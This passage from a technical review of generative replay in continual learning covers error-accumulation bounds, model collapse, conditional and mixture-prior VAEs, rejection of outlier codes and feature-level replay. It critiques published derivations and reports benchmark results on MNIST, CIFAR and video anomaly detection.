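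If every task varies along the direction by the same amount $\lambda$, the real data partly restores the variance lost in replay. The variance in the mixture for task $N$ is $\lambda - \frac{N-1}{2}\beta\sigma^2$, which falls half as fast as in the chain without new data. New tasks therefore help preserve variation they share with old tasks, but speed up the loss of variation found only in the old ones.

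### A bound on the accumulated error

Ye and Bors (2022), in *Lifelong Generative Modelling Using Dynamic Expansion Graph Model*, prove a bound that does not depend on linearity. They treat the VAE as a function $h$ that maps an image to its reconstruction, and the risk $R(h)$ is the average reconstruction error on a given distribution of images. Let $P_i$ be the real data of task $i$, $P_{1:t}$ the equal mixture of the first $t$ tasks, $M_i$ the mixture on which generator $i$ trained, and $G_i$ the distribution of its samples. In this notation, their result after $t$ tasks is

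$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_{P_i}(h) \;\le\; R_{M_t}(h) + D(P_{1:t}, M_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} D(M_i, G_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big[R_{G_i}(h) - R_{M_i}(h)\big].$$

The left side is what matters, the average error on real data from every task. On the right, the first term is the error on the mixture of real and replayed data, measured against the best network that the architecture allows. The quantity $D$ measures how far two distributions differ. Its main part is the discrepancy distance,

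$$\mathrm{disc}(P, Q) = \sup_{h, h'} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(h(x), h'(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(h(x), h'(x))\big] \Big|,$$

where $L$ is the loss. Two networks $h$ and $h'$ may disagree more on one distribution than on the other, and this is the largest such difference for any pair. The rest of $D$ is the error of the best available networks.

The first sum has one term for every generator whose samples were used to train the next, so it gets longer with each retraining. Ye and Bors use it to explain why generative replay fails on long sequences. If each generator reproduced its training mixture exactly, the discrepancies would be zero.

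The explanation is weaker than it looks, because a rising upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself rises. The looseness of this bound is visible in the proof. Ye and Bors first derive a shorter bound, which contains only the first two terms on the right. They then add $t-1$ further inequalities of the form $R_{M_i}(h) \le R_{G_i}(h) + D(M_i, G_i)$. Each adds a nonnegative quantity to the right side, so the longer bound is never tighter than the shorter one.

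The real accumulation is inside the term $D(P_{1:t}, M_t)$, the gap between the true data and the current mixture. The discrepancy distance obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With equal shares for all tasks, and ignoring differences between training and test images, this gives

$$\mathrm{disc}(P_{1:t}, M_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} i\;\mathrm{disc}(M_i, G_i).$$

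If every copy adds the same discrepancy $d$, the upper bound is $\frac{t-1}{2}d$. The factor $\frac{t-1}{2}$ is the average number of times a task's data has been copied, and it also appeared in the linear VAE for a feature that all tasks share. This too is only an upper bound, since errors in different rounds may cancel.

The theorem of Ye and Bors assumes that the tasks are independent and that the loss is a metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Squared error does not satisfy it. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared errors from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Ye and Bors still use squared error when they extend the bound to the ELBO, so that extension needs a correction, probably a constant factor that makes the bound even looser. The last line of the theorem's proof also swaps the labels of the two sums and counts two risk terms twice, but this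 mistake is harmless because the line before it is correct.

An earlier paper by Ye and Bors (2020), *Learning latent representations across multiple data domains using Lifelong VAEGAN*, uses the Wasserstein distance to compare each task's real data with its generated copy after all $K$ tasks. This distance is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The result also includes a separate term that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Replaying more images would reduce that term but not the distance, because a larger batch from a distorted generator is just as distorted.

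Proving that forgetting must happen requires an upper bound on how well a model can perform on real data. Ye and Bors (2022) derive one for the ELBO of a VAE in *Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization*. The bound falls as the data in the training memory diverges from the real data, and this can happen even while the VAE steadily improves on its training set.

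### A hundred tasks of permuted MNIST

In 2020, van de Ven and colleagues ran permuted MNIST with 100 shuffles instead of the usual ten, and tested the network without indicating which shuffle had been applied. The classifier and the VAE both had hidden layers of 2,000 units, and each task lasted 2,000 training steps. The main comparison was with SI, which Masse and colleagues had earlier found still averaged about 82 per cent accuracy after 100 tasks, against about 70 per cent for a streamlined EWC.

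Plain generative replay did better than SI for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15. Most earlier tests had stopped at five or ten tasks, too few to show such a drop. The curve resembles that of the linear chain, with a mild loss early and a steep one later.

Copying may not explain the whole drop. The VAE had to fit 100 unrelated scrambles into a network of fixed size, and it might have failed at that even with all the real data. By the last task, a step with 256 replayed images includes fewer than three from each earlier task on average, and the hard labels pass on the old classifier's mistakes. The experiment does not separate these causes. Training one VAE of the same size on real data from all the tasks together would help separate them, because any gap between its results and those of the replay-trained VAE would come from learning in sequence.

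In the same study, a modified version of replay beat SI even after 100 tasks, and together with SI it reached 90.4 per cent. The modified version used soft targets, a prior with a separate region for each class, and a decoder that switched off a different random set of units for each task. Task 1 was still copied 99 times, so replay can work over a long chain of copies if the error per copy is small enough. Since the method needed all three changes, no single flaw seems to explain why plain replay failed.

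SI probably helped for a different reason. It protects some of the old knowledge in the weights, so that knowledge never has to pass through generated images. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail in different ways, since replay depends on the generator capturing enough of the old data, while SI depends on identifying the weights that matter.

### Model collapse in other generators

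The same problem occurs wherever models train on model output. Shumailov and colleagues named it model collapse, and in 2024 they described a language model that, after nine generations of training on its own text, answered a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits. They distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases disappear while average performance may seem to improve, from a late stage, in which the model confuses concepts and loses most of its variety. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) illustrates model collapse with 40 generations of VAEs on MNIST, where each VAE after the first trains on images that the previous one decoded from random codes.

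Even an unbiased model drifts. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to $m$ samples from the previous one, using unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. The fitted mean then follows a random walk, and after $n$ generations the variance of the mean is $n\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ here is the variance of the original data.

For replay, this drift is usually small. On split MNIST, 2,000 training steps with 128 replayed images each use 256,000 samples per task. After 100 rounds, the mean would typically have moved by 2 per cent of a standard deviation. Systematic errors like the shrinkage in the linear VAE are a much greater danger to common features.

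Chance affects rare features more. If one sample in a thousand shows some unusual way of writing a 4, and each generator reproduces the proportions it was given, random variation over 100 rounds would typically change that share by about 60 per cent of its original size. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies this problem for a limited number of rounds and a fixed amount of real data. It tracks exact sample counts because smooth approximations miss what happens in the tails. It finds that two disturbances with the same variance can have opposite outcomes, depending on how far apart the groups in the data lie. The method measures how a model responds to a single round and predicts later rounds from that, so someone planning a long sequence of replay tasks could make a similar measurement after the first copy.

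Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse is avoidable if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that when linear regression is trained on a model's own answers, the test error grows without limit in one data regime and converges in another. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) requires training to keep the error in the model's parameters bounded, however many generations follow.

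The linear VAE satisfies this requirement when a fixed share $r$ of every training mixture is real data from the original distribution. The variance in the mixture then settles at

$$\lambda - \frac{1-r}{r}\,\beta\sigma^2.$$

With the earlier values, if half the training data is real, the strong direction stays at 0.9 indefinitely, and if a fifth is real, it stays at 0.6. If a tenth is real, it falls to 0.1, all of which comes from the real images, because the generator's own samples have lost the feature.

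Generative replay cannot simply adopt this solution, because the new real data belongs to new tasks. The reassuring results on accumulation apply to what the tasks have in common, but not to a digit that appeared only in the first task. Keeping a small store of real old images would supply the missing data, but would sacrifice the storage and privacy advantages that were the reason for using a generator.

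### Fewer copies

The most direct remedy is to train generators on generated samples less often. With one generator per task, like the generative classifier's separate VAE for each digit, no generator learns from generated samples, but storage grows with every task. Only the decoder of a frozen generator has to be stored, and five decoders from the split MNIST experiments would take about 10 MB, a little over a fifth of the size of the uncompressed training images. Each generator also has to learn separately what the tasks have in common.

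*Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* uses one VAE for each type of phone or other device, a compromise between a single generator for all tasks and one for each task. The main model predicts how long data takes to cross a mobile network, and each task combines a type of device with a position or pattern of movement. The VAEs are a variety designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. In the 12-task sequences, two generators train on six tasks each, so data from the first task is copied 5 times instead of 11. In the 18-task sequences, three generators reduce the number of copies from 17 to 5.

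The multiple generators gave lower prediction error and less forgetting than a single one in every sequence. The type of generator also mattered, since a single specialised VAE clearly beat a single ordinary VAE. The researchers attribute the remaining failures of a single generator to its tendency to learn the bulk of the data and lose the smaller groups. Using multiple generators requires knowing beforehand which property divides the data well. Device type was a good choice because earlier measurements had shown that delays depend strongly on it, but most data streams do not come with such a label.

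Growing mixtures try to make this choice automatically. Ye and Bors's 2022 work on memorization adds new VAEs to a mixture as the data changes and freezes the old ones, without being told when tasks change. To decide what to learn from, it keeps a short-term buffer of recent images and a long-term buffer of images as different from one another as possible. Because the buffers hold real data, the method is unsuitable where keeping data is forbidden. BooVAE, which García-Santaclara and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, applies a similar idea to the prior, adding components that bring it closer to the aggregate posterior.

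### More faithful copies

Other remedies accept the chain of copies and try to lose less at each step. Ramapuram and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the student VAE's encoder close to the teacher's on generated images. If the teacher assigns an image a code with mean $m$ and standard deviation $S$, and the student assigns it $\mu$ and $s$, the penalty in each latent dimension is the KL divergence

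$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{S^2} + \frac{(\mu - m)^2}{S^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s^2}{S^2}\right).$$

Moving the student's mean by one of the teacher's standard deviations adds 0.5 nats to the penalty. The student therefore keeps the old arrangement of codes instead of learning a new one in each round. The published objective mistakenly adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would drive the two encoders apart, but the accompanying text makes clear that they are meant to stay close.

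On 44,218 face photographs, an epoch (one pass through the data) took 56.6 seconds with replay and the penalty, including the time to generate the replayed images. This was 31 per cent longer than the 43.1 seconds for a VAE with no protection against forgetting. The penalty acts on images that the teacher has already generated, so it cannot restore detail that the teacher's decoder has lost. Ramapuram and colleagues still saw performance decline slowly over time, which they attribute mainly to poor samples compounding. A similar penalty on the decoder's output made their results worse.

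Huang, An and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Generative Learning via Knowledge Reconstruction*, put the constraint on the decoder and reported better results. Their VAE takes the class label as an input. During task $t$, the method draws a random code $z$ and an old label $y$, and penalises the difference between the new decoder's output $g_t(z, y)$ and the frozen decoder's output $g_{t-1}(z, y)$. The penalty has weight $t-1$, which again gives each old task as much influence as the new one. The encoder trains only on real images from the current task.

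Training the new decoder to match the old one on the same code removes one cause of blur, the averaging of images whose codes overlap, because each code then has exactly one correct image. In the linear VAE, the best match comes from copying the old decoder's weights, so the first generation loses $\beta\sigma^2$ but later ones lose nothing. Huang and colleagues go too far in describing their method as free from the errors that accumulate through generated samples. The frozen decoder's outputs are also generated samples, and any mismatch left after one round becomes part of the target for the next.

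The test used MNIST, with one digit per task and only five epochs of training on each. The accuracy below is for a classifier trained only on generated images and tested on real ones. The Fréchet inception distance is on a different scale from the one used earlier for fitted priors, but lower is still better.

| Training of the VAE on ten digits | Accuracy (%) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| One digit after another, no protection | 47.0 | 0.43 |
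| Ordinary generative replay | 82.7 | 0.51 |
| Matching the old decoder | 82.3 | 0.33 |
| Matching, plus a second pass through the encoder | 83.9 | 0.31 |
| Joint training on all digits, ordinary VAE | 85.9 | 0.33 |

After nine rounds of ordinary replay, accuracy was about three points lower than with joint training, and the distance had risen by more than half. Matching the decoders brought the distance back to the level of joint training but did not improve accuracy. The small gain in accuracy came from the extra pass through the encoder, which checks that reconstructed images have sensible codes. Much of the visible decay over ten tasks is therefore harmless to a digit classifier. This fits the earlier evidence that rough samples are good enough, but the sequence was too short to reach the sudden fall seen on permuted MNIST.

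Matching also took less time on Fashion-MNIST, reaching its best accuracy in 157 seconds, compared with 217 for ordinary VAE replay. However, it needs class labels, and Huang and colleagues say that more complex images remain an open problem.

Diffusion models have a similar problem. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that ordinary replay can degrade denoising because the whole process drifts from task to task. Generative distillation, a remedy similar to the one for VAEs, trains the new model to match the old model's noise predictions at every denoising step rather than only imitate its finished images. The paper combines this with a form of EWC, so some of the old knowledge stays in the weights and does not depend on the samples, as with SI on permuted MNIST.

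## Controlling which past classes are generated

When a VAE samples from a standard normal prior, the class of each replayed image is random, even if each generator faithfully copies the one before it. Some old classes may therefore appear too rarely, and the old main model may mislabel images that blend two classes.

### How old classes go missing

In *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning*, Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues (2018) call this uncontrolled version marginal replay. The old classifier labels the images after they are generated. In conditional replay, the generator produces images of a requested class, so their labels are already known and the method doesn't need the old classifier.

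They compared the two on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with one new class per task and about 6,000 real images in each. For marginal replay, they generated as many images as all earlier tasks contained, so the number rose from 6,000 in the second task to 54,000 in the tenth. When they generated only a tenth as many, the oldest classes were strongly under-represented in the generator's output.

If every image counts equally, the first class's share of the training data shrinks quickly. In the second task, 600 generated images of the first class join 6,000 real images, so the first class makes up one eleventh of the mixture. A generator that reproduces this mixture faithfully will supply 1,200 images for the third task, of which only about 109 will show the first class. By the tenth task, the first class makes up about one image in 92,000, so the training set of 11,400 images probably contains none.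 A conditional generator can instead supply 600 images of every old class for each task.

Marginal replay scored slightly higher than conditional replay with the full number of generated images, but conditional replay was better with a tenth as many. The comparison also varied the type of generator, because the marginal generators were all GANs and the conditional ones were a GAN and a VAE.

Lesort and colleagues conclude that marginal replay has to generate more images with every task, but this is true only if all images have equal weight. The $1/N$ weighting described earlier keeps the classes balanced with a fixed batch size, and Lesort's thesis *Continual Learning* suggests studying this kind of balancing. But the weights preserve the proportions the last generator produced, including any shortage of a class. Conditional replay resets the proportions in every round, so such errors don't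 accumulate.

### Giving the decoder the label

The decoder of a conditional VAE takes a latent code and a class label. The label is usually a row of zeros with a 1 in the position of the class. During training, the encoder turns an image into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code and the true label. To replay the digit 4, the decoder takes a code drawn from the standard normal prior and the label 4.

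Since the label identifies the class, the code only has to represent differences within the class, such as the slant and thickness of a digit. The KL term favours this because it penalises information in the code that the decoder could get from the label. All the classes can then occupy the same region of latent space, leaving no gaps between class clusters where samples from the prior could land.

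Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, tested VAEs with and without the label. They trained each generator on ten classes, one at a time, then trained a classifier on its images and tested the classifier on real ones. The table shows average accuracy (%) over eight runs.

| How the VAE learned the ten classes | MNIST, no label | MNIST, label | Fashion-MNIST, no label | Fashion-MNIST, label |
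|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay | 79.4 | 85.0 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| Replay of 10 stored images per class | 93.0 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| Joint training | 96.9 | 96.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 |

With generative replay, the label closed about a third of the gap to joint training on MNIST and a little over half of it on Fashion-MNIST. It did not help in joint training and lowered accuracy with stored images, so it seems to help with problems specific to generated data. Labels did not help GANs. With generative replay, an ordinary GAN reached 95.8 per cent on MNIST and 81.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, while a GAN with labels reached 93.9 and 73.0 per cent and produced noisier images.

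The table probably understates the benefit for VAEs, because a classifier trained on the complete dataset labelled the images from generators without labels. A continual learner would have no such classifier. Lesort also notes in the thesis that this labelling can raise the scores of poor generators. A VAE with no protection against forgetting scored 39.0 per cent on MNIST, although it could produce only the last digit and should have scored about 10 per cent. Its blurred images had received various wrong labels, some of which happened to be useful.

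Conditional replay labels each generated image with the requested class without checking that the image matches it. If the decoder has started to confuse 4s with 9s, an image that looks like a 9 may enter the training data as a 4. Van de Ven and colleagues' 2020 method avoids this by choosing the class to generate but labelling the image with the main model's predictions.

### A prior with one mode per class

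The 2020 method puts the class into the prior. It replaces the standard normal distribution with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each of the $C$ classes:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathcal{N}\big(z \mid m_c, S_c^2\big)$$

Each of these distributions is a mode of the prior, with a mean $m_{c,j}$ and a standard deviation $S_{c,j}$ in every latent dimension $j$. Training adjusts these values together with the network's weights. To generate a replayed image, the method picks an old class uniformly at random, draws a code from that class's mode and decodes it.

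For a real image with a hard label $y$, the KL term compares the encoder's distribution with the mode of class $y$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\frac{s_j^2 + (\mu_j - m_{y,j})^2}{S_{y,j}^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_j^2}{S_{y,j}^2}\right)$$

This is the usual formula when the mode has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The published version has its signs reversed, as does the 2018 appendix.

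This change fixes the gap in the earlier example of two tasks with codes clustered around −2 and +2. Suppose each cluster has an overall standard deviation of 0.5, and each image's distribution within it has a standard deviation of 0.25. The KL term averages 3.01 nats per image under the standard normal prior and 0.69 under a mixture prior with a mode matching each cluster. The mixture prior removes the 2.32 nats that came from keeping the clusters away from the centre. The remaining 0.69 nats come from encoding differences between images of the same class.

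Sampling also improves. About 95 per cent of draws now fall within two standard deviations of a cluster's centre, so only about 6 images in a replayed batch of 128 come from further out, compared with 88 before.

The repair depends on how well each mode fits the real codes of its class. If people write 7s with and without a crossbar, the codes for 7 may form two clusters, and a single normal distribution would again put some draws between them. The hard-label KL term also measures only the distance from an image's code to its own mode, so it wouldn't penalize two classes for having modes in the same place. The reconstruction term keeps the modes apart, as does the classifier in a merged network, which shares its layers with the encoder.

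Replayed images have soft targets, so they do not belong to a single mode. For the blurred digit in the earlier example, which might be a 7, a 1 or a 2, the prior is a mixture of these three modes, weighted by the old main model's probabilities. Writing $\tilde{y}_c$ for the weight of class $c$, the KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\ln q(z \mid x) - \ln \sum_c \tilde{y}_c\, \mathcal{N}\big(z \mid m_c, S_c^2\big)\Big].$$

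Hard labels cause no difficulty because the logarithm of one normal density is a quadratic function of $z$, and its average under the encoder's distribution has an exact formula. The logarithm of a sum of densities does not simplify in this way, so van de Ven and colleagues estimate its average by drawing one code per image with the reparameterisation trick and evaluating the logarithm there. This makes the KL term noisier for replayed images than for real ones but adds little computation.

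### Switching off part of the decoder

The same 2020 method also gates the decoder. It assigns each class a randomly chosen set of units in every hidden layer and sets their output to zero whenever the decoder reconstructs or generates that class. These sets stay fixed throughout training. On permuted MNIST, the method assigns them by task instead of by class. A search over several values sets the percentage of units switched off.

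Masse and colleagues had earlier gated the main network in this way, but that requires knowing the task at test time, so it cannot be used for class-incremental learning. Gating the decoder avoids this problem because the decoder runs only during training, when the class of each real image is known and the class of each replayed image has been chosen.

Gating reduces forgetting in the decoder because classes share fewer weights. Suppose that it switches off 80 per cent of the units in each hidden layer, leaving 20 per cent on for each class. A class uses a weight between two hidden layers only if the units at both ends are on, so any other class uses about 4 per cent of the weights that the first class uses. Ten new classes would together use about a third of those weights, and 99 would use 98 per cent. Gating therefore slows the overwriting of old classes but cannot replace rehearsal over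 a long sequence.

Van de Ven and colleagues found that both the mixture prior and gating helped mainly in combination with the other changes. One reason may be that the prior and the gates need to correspond to the same class. With a standard normal prior, their method chooses which units are active at random, so a code that would normally produce a 3 may pass through the units assigned to 8. On CIFAR-100, both controls improve accuracy, but less than replaying hidden features does.

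### Rejecting codes far from real data

One can also keep the standard normal prior and discard the bad draws. This approach uses a VAE with a classifier that takes the latent code as its input. Lavda, Ramapuram and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Classification Learning Using Generative Models*, derived its objective, a lower bound on the joint probability of an image and its label:

$$\log p(x, y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big]$$

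The first two terms are the ELBO, and the last is the negative classification loss. A single draw from the prior now gives both an image and its label, but the class is still random. On five permuted MNIST tasks, this model kept its accuracy high with replay, while the same model without replay lost much of its accuracy after the first task.

Mundt and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, use the same objective with a weight $\beta$ on the KL term. They point out that a linear classifier needs the classes to form separate clusters in latent space, which widens the mismatch with the prior. Their method, OpenVAE, finds out after each task where the codes of familiar data lie:

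1. Take all the training examples that the model classifies correctly and average their codes by class. This gives a centre $\bar{z}_c$ for each class.
2. Measure the distance $d$ from each example's code to the centre of its class. Mundt and colleagues use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two codes and not on their lengths.
3. For each class, fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest 5 per cent of these distances. The fit gives a starting point $\tau_c$, a scale $\lambda_c$ and a shape $\kappa_c$.
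4. During replay, draw a code from the prior and compute its outlier probability

$$\omega(z) = \min_c \left[1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d(\bar{z}_c, z) - \tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right)\right],$$

counting a class as zero if the distance is below $\tau_c$. Discard the code if $\omega(z)$ exceeds 0.01, and decode it otherwise.

The published formula has an absolute value around $d - \tau_c$, which is presumably a slip, because taken literally it would also reject codes very close to a class centre. In effect, a code passes if it lies within the distance of some class centre that covers roughly 95 per cent of that class's own codes. Rejection takes little computation because discarded codes never reach the decoder, where most of the computation happens. Cosine distance would be useless in the one-dimensional example, since 0.1 and 2 point in the same direction. It makes more sense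 with the 60 latent dimensions of the study's larger networks, because almost all draws from the prior have similar lengths and differ mainly in direction.

Mundt and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of two classes each. AudioMNIST consists of recordings of spoken digits, which they converted to images. The figures are average final accuracies over five runs, in per cent.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AudioMNIST |
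|---|---|---|---|
| Replay without rejection | 60.9 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| Replay with rejection | 87.3 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Rejection and a larger network | 93.2 | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| Joint training, small network | 98.8 | 87.4 | 96.4 |

The gain on MNIST is large, but it starts from a weak baseline. Van de Ven and Tolias got 91.2 per cent from plain generative replay on the same kind of test. The baseline may be weak because the published loss gives new and replayed data equal weight, so each old task's share halves in every round, with or without rejection. On Fashion-MNIST, rejection adds only 3.4 points, so something other than stray codes must cause most of the loss. Adding a decoder that generates pixels one at a time raised the score with rejection to 80.9 per cent, which suggests that image quality was a large part of the problem.

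After the first task, the centres of old classes are found using replayed images, so if a class's images drift, its boundary drifts with them. According to *Deep evolving semi-supervised anomaly detection* (2024), replaying samples that don't represent their class gradually moves the class means in latent space away from their original positions. Rejection should slow this movement but cannot reverse it.

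The same test can be applied to incoming data, since ordinary classifiers assign a known class even to unfamiliar inputs. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST flagged as unfamiliar at least 94.8 per cent of the images in each of six unrelated datasets, and 5.2 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST test images. A test based on the uncertainty of the classifier's probabilities flagged only 38 to 67 per cent of the unrelated images.

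### When labels are missing or classes are rare

Every control described so far needs class labels during training. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge this for the mixture prior and gating, and suggest using another kind of context when there are no labels. Rejection needs labels because it computes a centre for each class.

Without labels, a model can look for groups in the latent codes. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (CURL, 2019) does this without being told when tasks change. It represents latent space as a mixture of normal distributions, infers which component an input belongs to, and adds components for new concepts. It generates replay data by sampling from this mixture. On MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, it learned to separate the classes.

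*Replay to Remember (R2R)* (2025) presents a similar method. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the codes of new real data and replayed old data together, so the groups cover all the tasks so far. However, the groups may not match the classes. If 4s and 9s end up in one group and 1s are split between two, drawing equally from every group will still give the classes unequal shares.

Rare classes are hard to generate well even with labels. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) explains that the KL term may dominate for a small class and push its codes towards the prior. A conditional GAN may also favour the common classes if its training labels are unbalanced. A mixture prior should reduce the first problem, because it pulls a rare class towards its own mode instead of a centre shared with common classes. However, the generated images can still be only as varied as the few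 real examples, no matter how many are generated.

*Data-Free Generative Replay for Class-Incremental Learning on Imbalanced Data* (2024) proposes changing the class proportions during training, replaying a class more often when the main model has a higher average loss on its replayed images. For real images, the method uses focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. However, a class may have a high loss because its generated images are poor, and the rule would then replay more of those poor images.

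In *CADE*, Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues (2025) train a detector of unusual events in surveillance video on one camera scene after another, without keeping the old footage. Each label covers a whole video, so a video marked as anomalous contains an event such as a theft or an assault but may also contain many normal segments. Hashimoto and colleagues expect plain generative replay to drift towards normal data, because normal segments dominate the training data and some carry the wrong label. The detector would then rehearse few of the anomalies it is supposed to recognise.

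The method has separate generators for normal and anomalous videos and adds a fixed amount of data from each. The generators produce features from a pretrained video network, not images. They are VAEs with a private latent space for each class and a shared one for what the classes have in common, and they are trained with discriminators that evaluate their output. The scores below are the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous frame above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. ShanghaiTech has 13 scenes and the Charlotte dataset has 4.

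| Training | ShanghaiTech | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 0.677 |
| Replay from two ordinary VAEs | 0.693 | 0.536 |
| Replay from the specialised pair of generators | 0.798 | 0.687 |
| Full method, with several detectors combined | 0.849 | 0.767 |
| Joint training on all scenes | 0.852 | 0.773 |

The full method comes within 0.006 of joint training on both datasets, but the ablation does not test the predicted drift because it has no version with a single generator. Even the weakest form of replay in the table uses one VAE per label, and on the Charlotte videos it did worse than no replay. Its scores also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 on ShanghaiTech and 0.10 on Charlotte. The labels may partly explain these results. If many of the segments used to train the anomaly generator are actually normal, it will also generate normal segments,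 and the detector will be trained to treat them as anomalies.

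## Natural images and the move from pixels to internal features

Generative replay with a VAE prevents most forgetting on handwritten digits, but on photographs its basic form can do more harm than good. In 2020, van de Ven and colleagues tested it on split CIFAR-100, where a network learns 100 kinds of object in ten batches of ten. In the easier version, the network knows which batch an image comes from and only has to choose among that batch's ten classes. EWC, SI and LwF prevented almost all forgetting there, but a classifier that replayed images from a VAE did worse than one with no protection.

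The weighting of old and new data may explain why bad images do damage instead of merely failing to help. By the tenth batch, replayed images carry 90 per cent of the weight in the loss, so most of the training signal comes from images that barely resemble photographs. The old classifier has to give each one a hard label from the classes of a randomly chosen earlier batch, whatever the image looks like.

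Pixel-level replay did no better on the harder version of the task, in which the network has to choose among all the classes. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021), van de Ven, Li and Tolias reported that it scored 9.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 8.0 per cent for an unprotected network and 54.1 per cent for joint training. On CIFAR-10, with five batches of two classes and no pretrained layers, it scored 17.2 per cent, against 18.7 per cent for an unprotected network and 82.1 per cent for joint training. A network that remembers only the last batch can't score above 10 per cent on CIFAR-100 or 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, so replay had preserved almost nothing.

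### Why generated photographs fail

Lesort and colleagues had already reported trouble with CIFAR-10 in 2018. They trained a generator one class at a time, using WGAN-GP because it had made the most satisfying CIFAR-10 images of the six models they tried. After the first class, it produced rough but recognisable aeroplanes. By the tenth, the samples were blurry and the categories were indistinguishable. They attribute this to small errors that grew from task to task.

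As a control, they also trained a separate generator on each class, so that no generator learned from another's samples. The images looked satisfactory, but a classifier trained on them still did badly on real photographs, which suggests that training generators on generated samples was not the only problem.

Van de Ven and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this control with VAEs in a 2021 study. They trained one VAE on the real images of each CIFAR-10 class, then trained a classifier on a mix of samples from all ten. The classifier reached 13.7 per cent accuracy on real images, against 10 per cent for guessing. The same procedure gave 85.9 per cent on MNIST. No VAE was trained on another's samples and the classifier had no earlier tasks to forget, so errors that build up over tasks can't be the main cause of the failure. VAEs of this size don't produce CIFAR-10 images good enough to train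 a classifier.

Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10 in a setting where the network goes through the data only once, though they give no score for replay there. On digits, they had improved replay by searching the latent space for images whose predicted labels the next training step would change most, such as 4s and 7s that resemble the incoming 9s, while penalising images that the old classifier is unsure about. Accuracy on split MNIST rose from 79.3 to 82.1 per cent. In an ablation without the penalty, the method did worse than plain replay (78.3 against 80.0), so most of the benefit depended on keeping ambiguous images out.

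For CIFAR-10, Aljundi and colleagues gave up on generating images from scratch. They used an autoencoder to compress real images into 320 numbers each, stored those, and replayed the reconstructions. But the classifier trained on real images of the new classes and reconstructed images of the old ones, so it could use the difference in texture to tell them apart. At test time, when all the images are real, it would then assign every image to a class from the latest task. Passing the new images through the autoencoder as well removed this difference and improved accuracy significantly. They suggest that generative replay may have the same problem. The method of Kamra and colleagues would have avoided it, because it trained the classifier on reconstructions of new images.

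The shortcut helps a classifier only when the classifier must choose between old and new classes. It therefore can't explain why pixel-level replay failed on CIFAR-100 when the batch was known, and poor generated images are the likelier cause.

### Generating features instead of pixels

Van de Ven and colleagues argued in 2020 that a high-quality generator takes a lot of computation to train and sample from, and is hard to train on one task after another. Instead of improving the generator, they made its job easier by having it produce the classifier's hidden features, a method called internal replay.

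1. Train a network with five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, to classify CIFAR-10. Then freeze those layers.
2. Pass each new CIFAR-100 image through the frozen layers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and the layers turn it into 1,024 features, arranged as 256 channels on a 2-by-2 grid.
3. Train the VAE on these features. Its encoder and decoder each have two layers of 2,000 units, and the latent code has 100 dimensions.
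4. For replay, decode a latent code into 1,024 features and feed them into the trainable layers of the classifier, skipping the frozen ones.

If $h_i$ is a feature of the original image and $\hat{h}_i$ its decoded copy, the reconstruction term becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{1024} \big(h_i - \hat{h}_i\big)^2\right].$$

The published description gives binary cross-entropy as the reconstruction term for pixels. Binary cross-entropy requires values between 0 and 1, but the study standardised its photographs, so many pixel values were negative. The pixel-level experiments on photographs presumably used squared error too.

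Minimising squared error still leads to averaging, but averaging does less damage to features than to pixels. The frozen layers halve the width and height of the image four times, so each of the four positions in the final grid summarises a large area. A one-pixel shift should therefore change the features at each position only a little, and the average of the original and shifted features is probably close to both.

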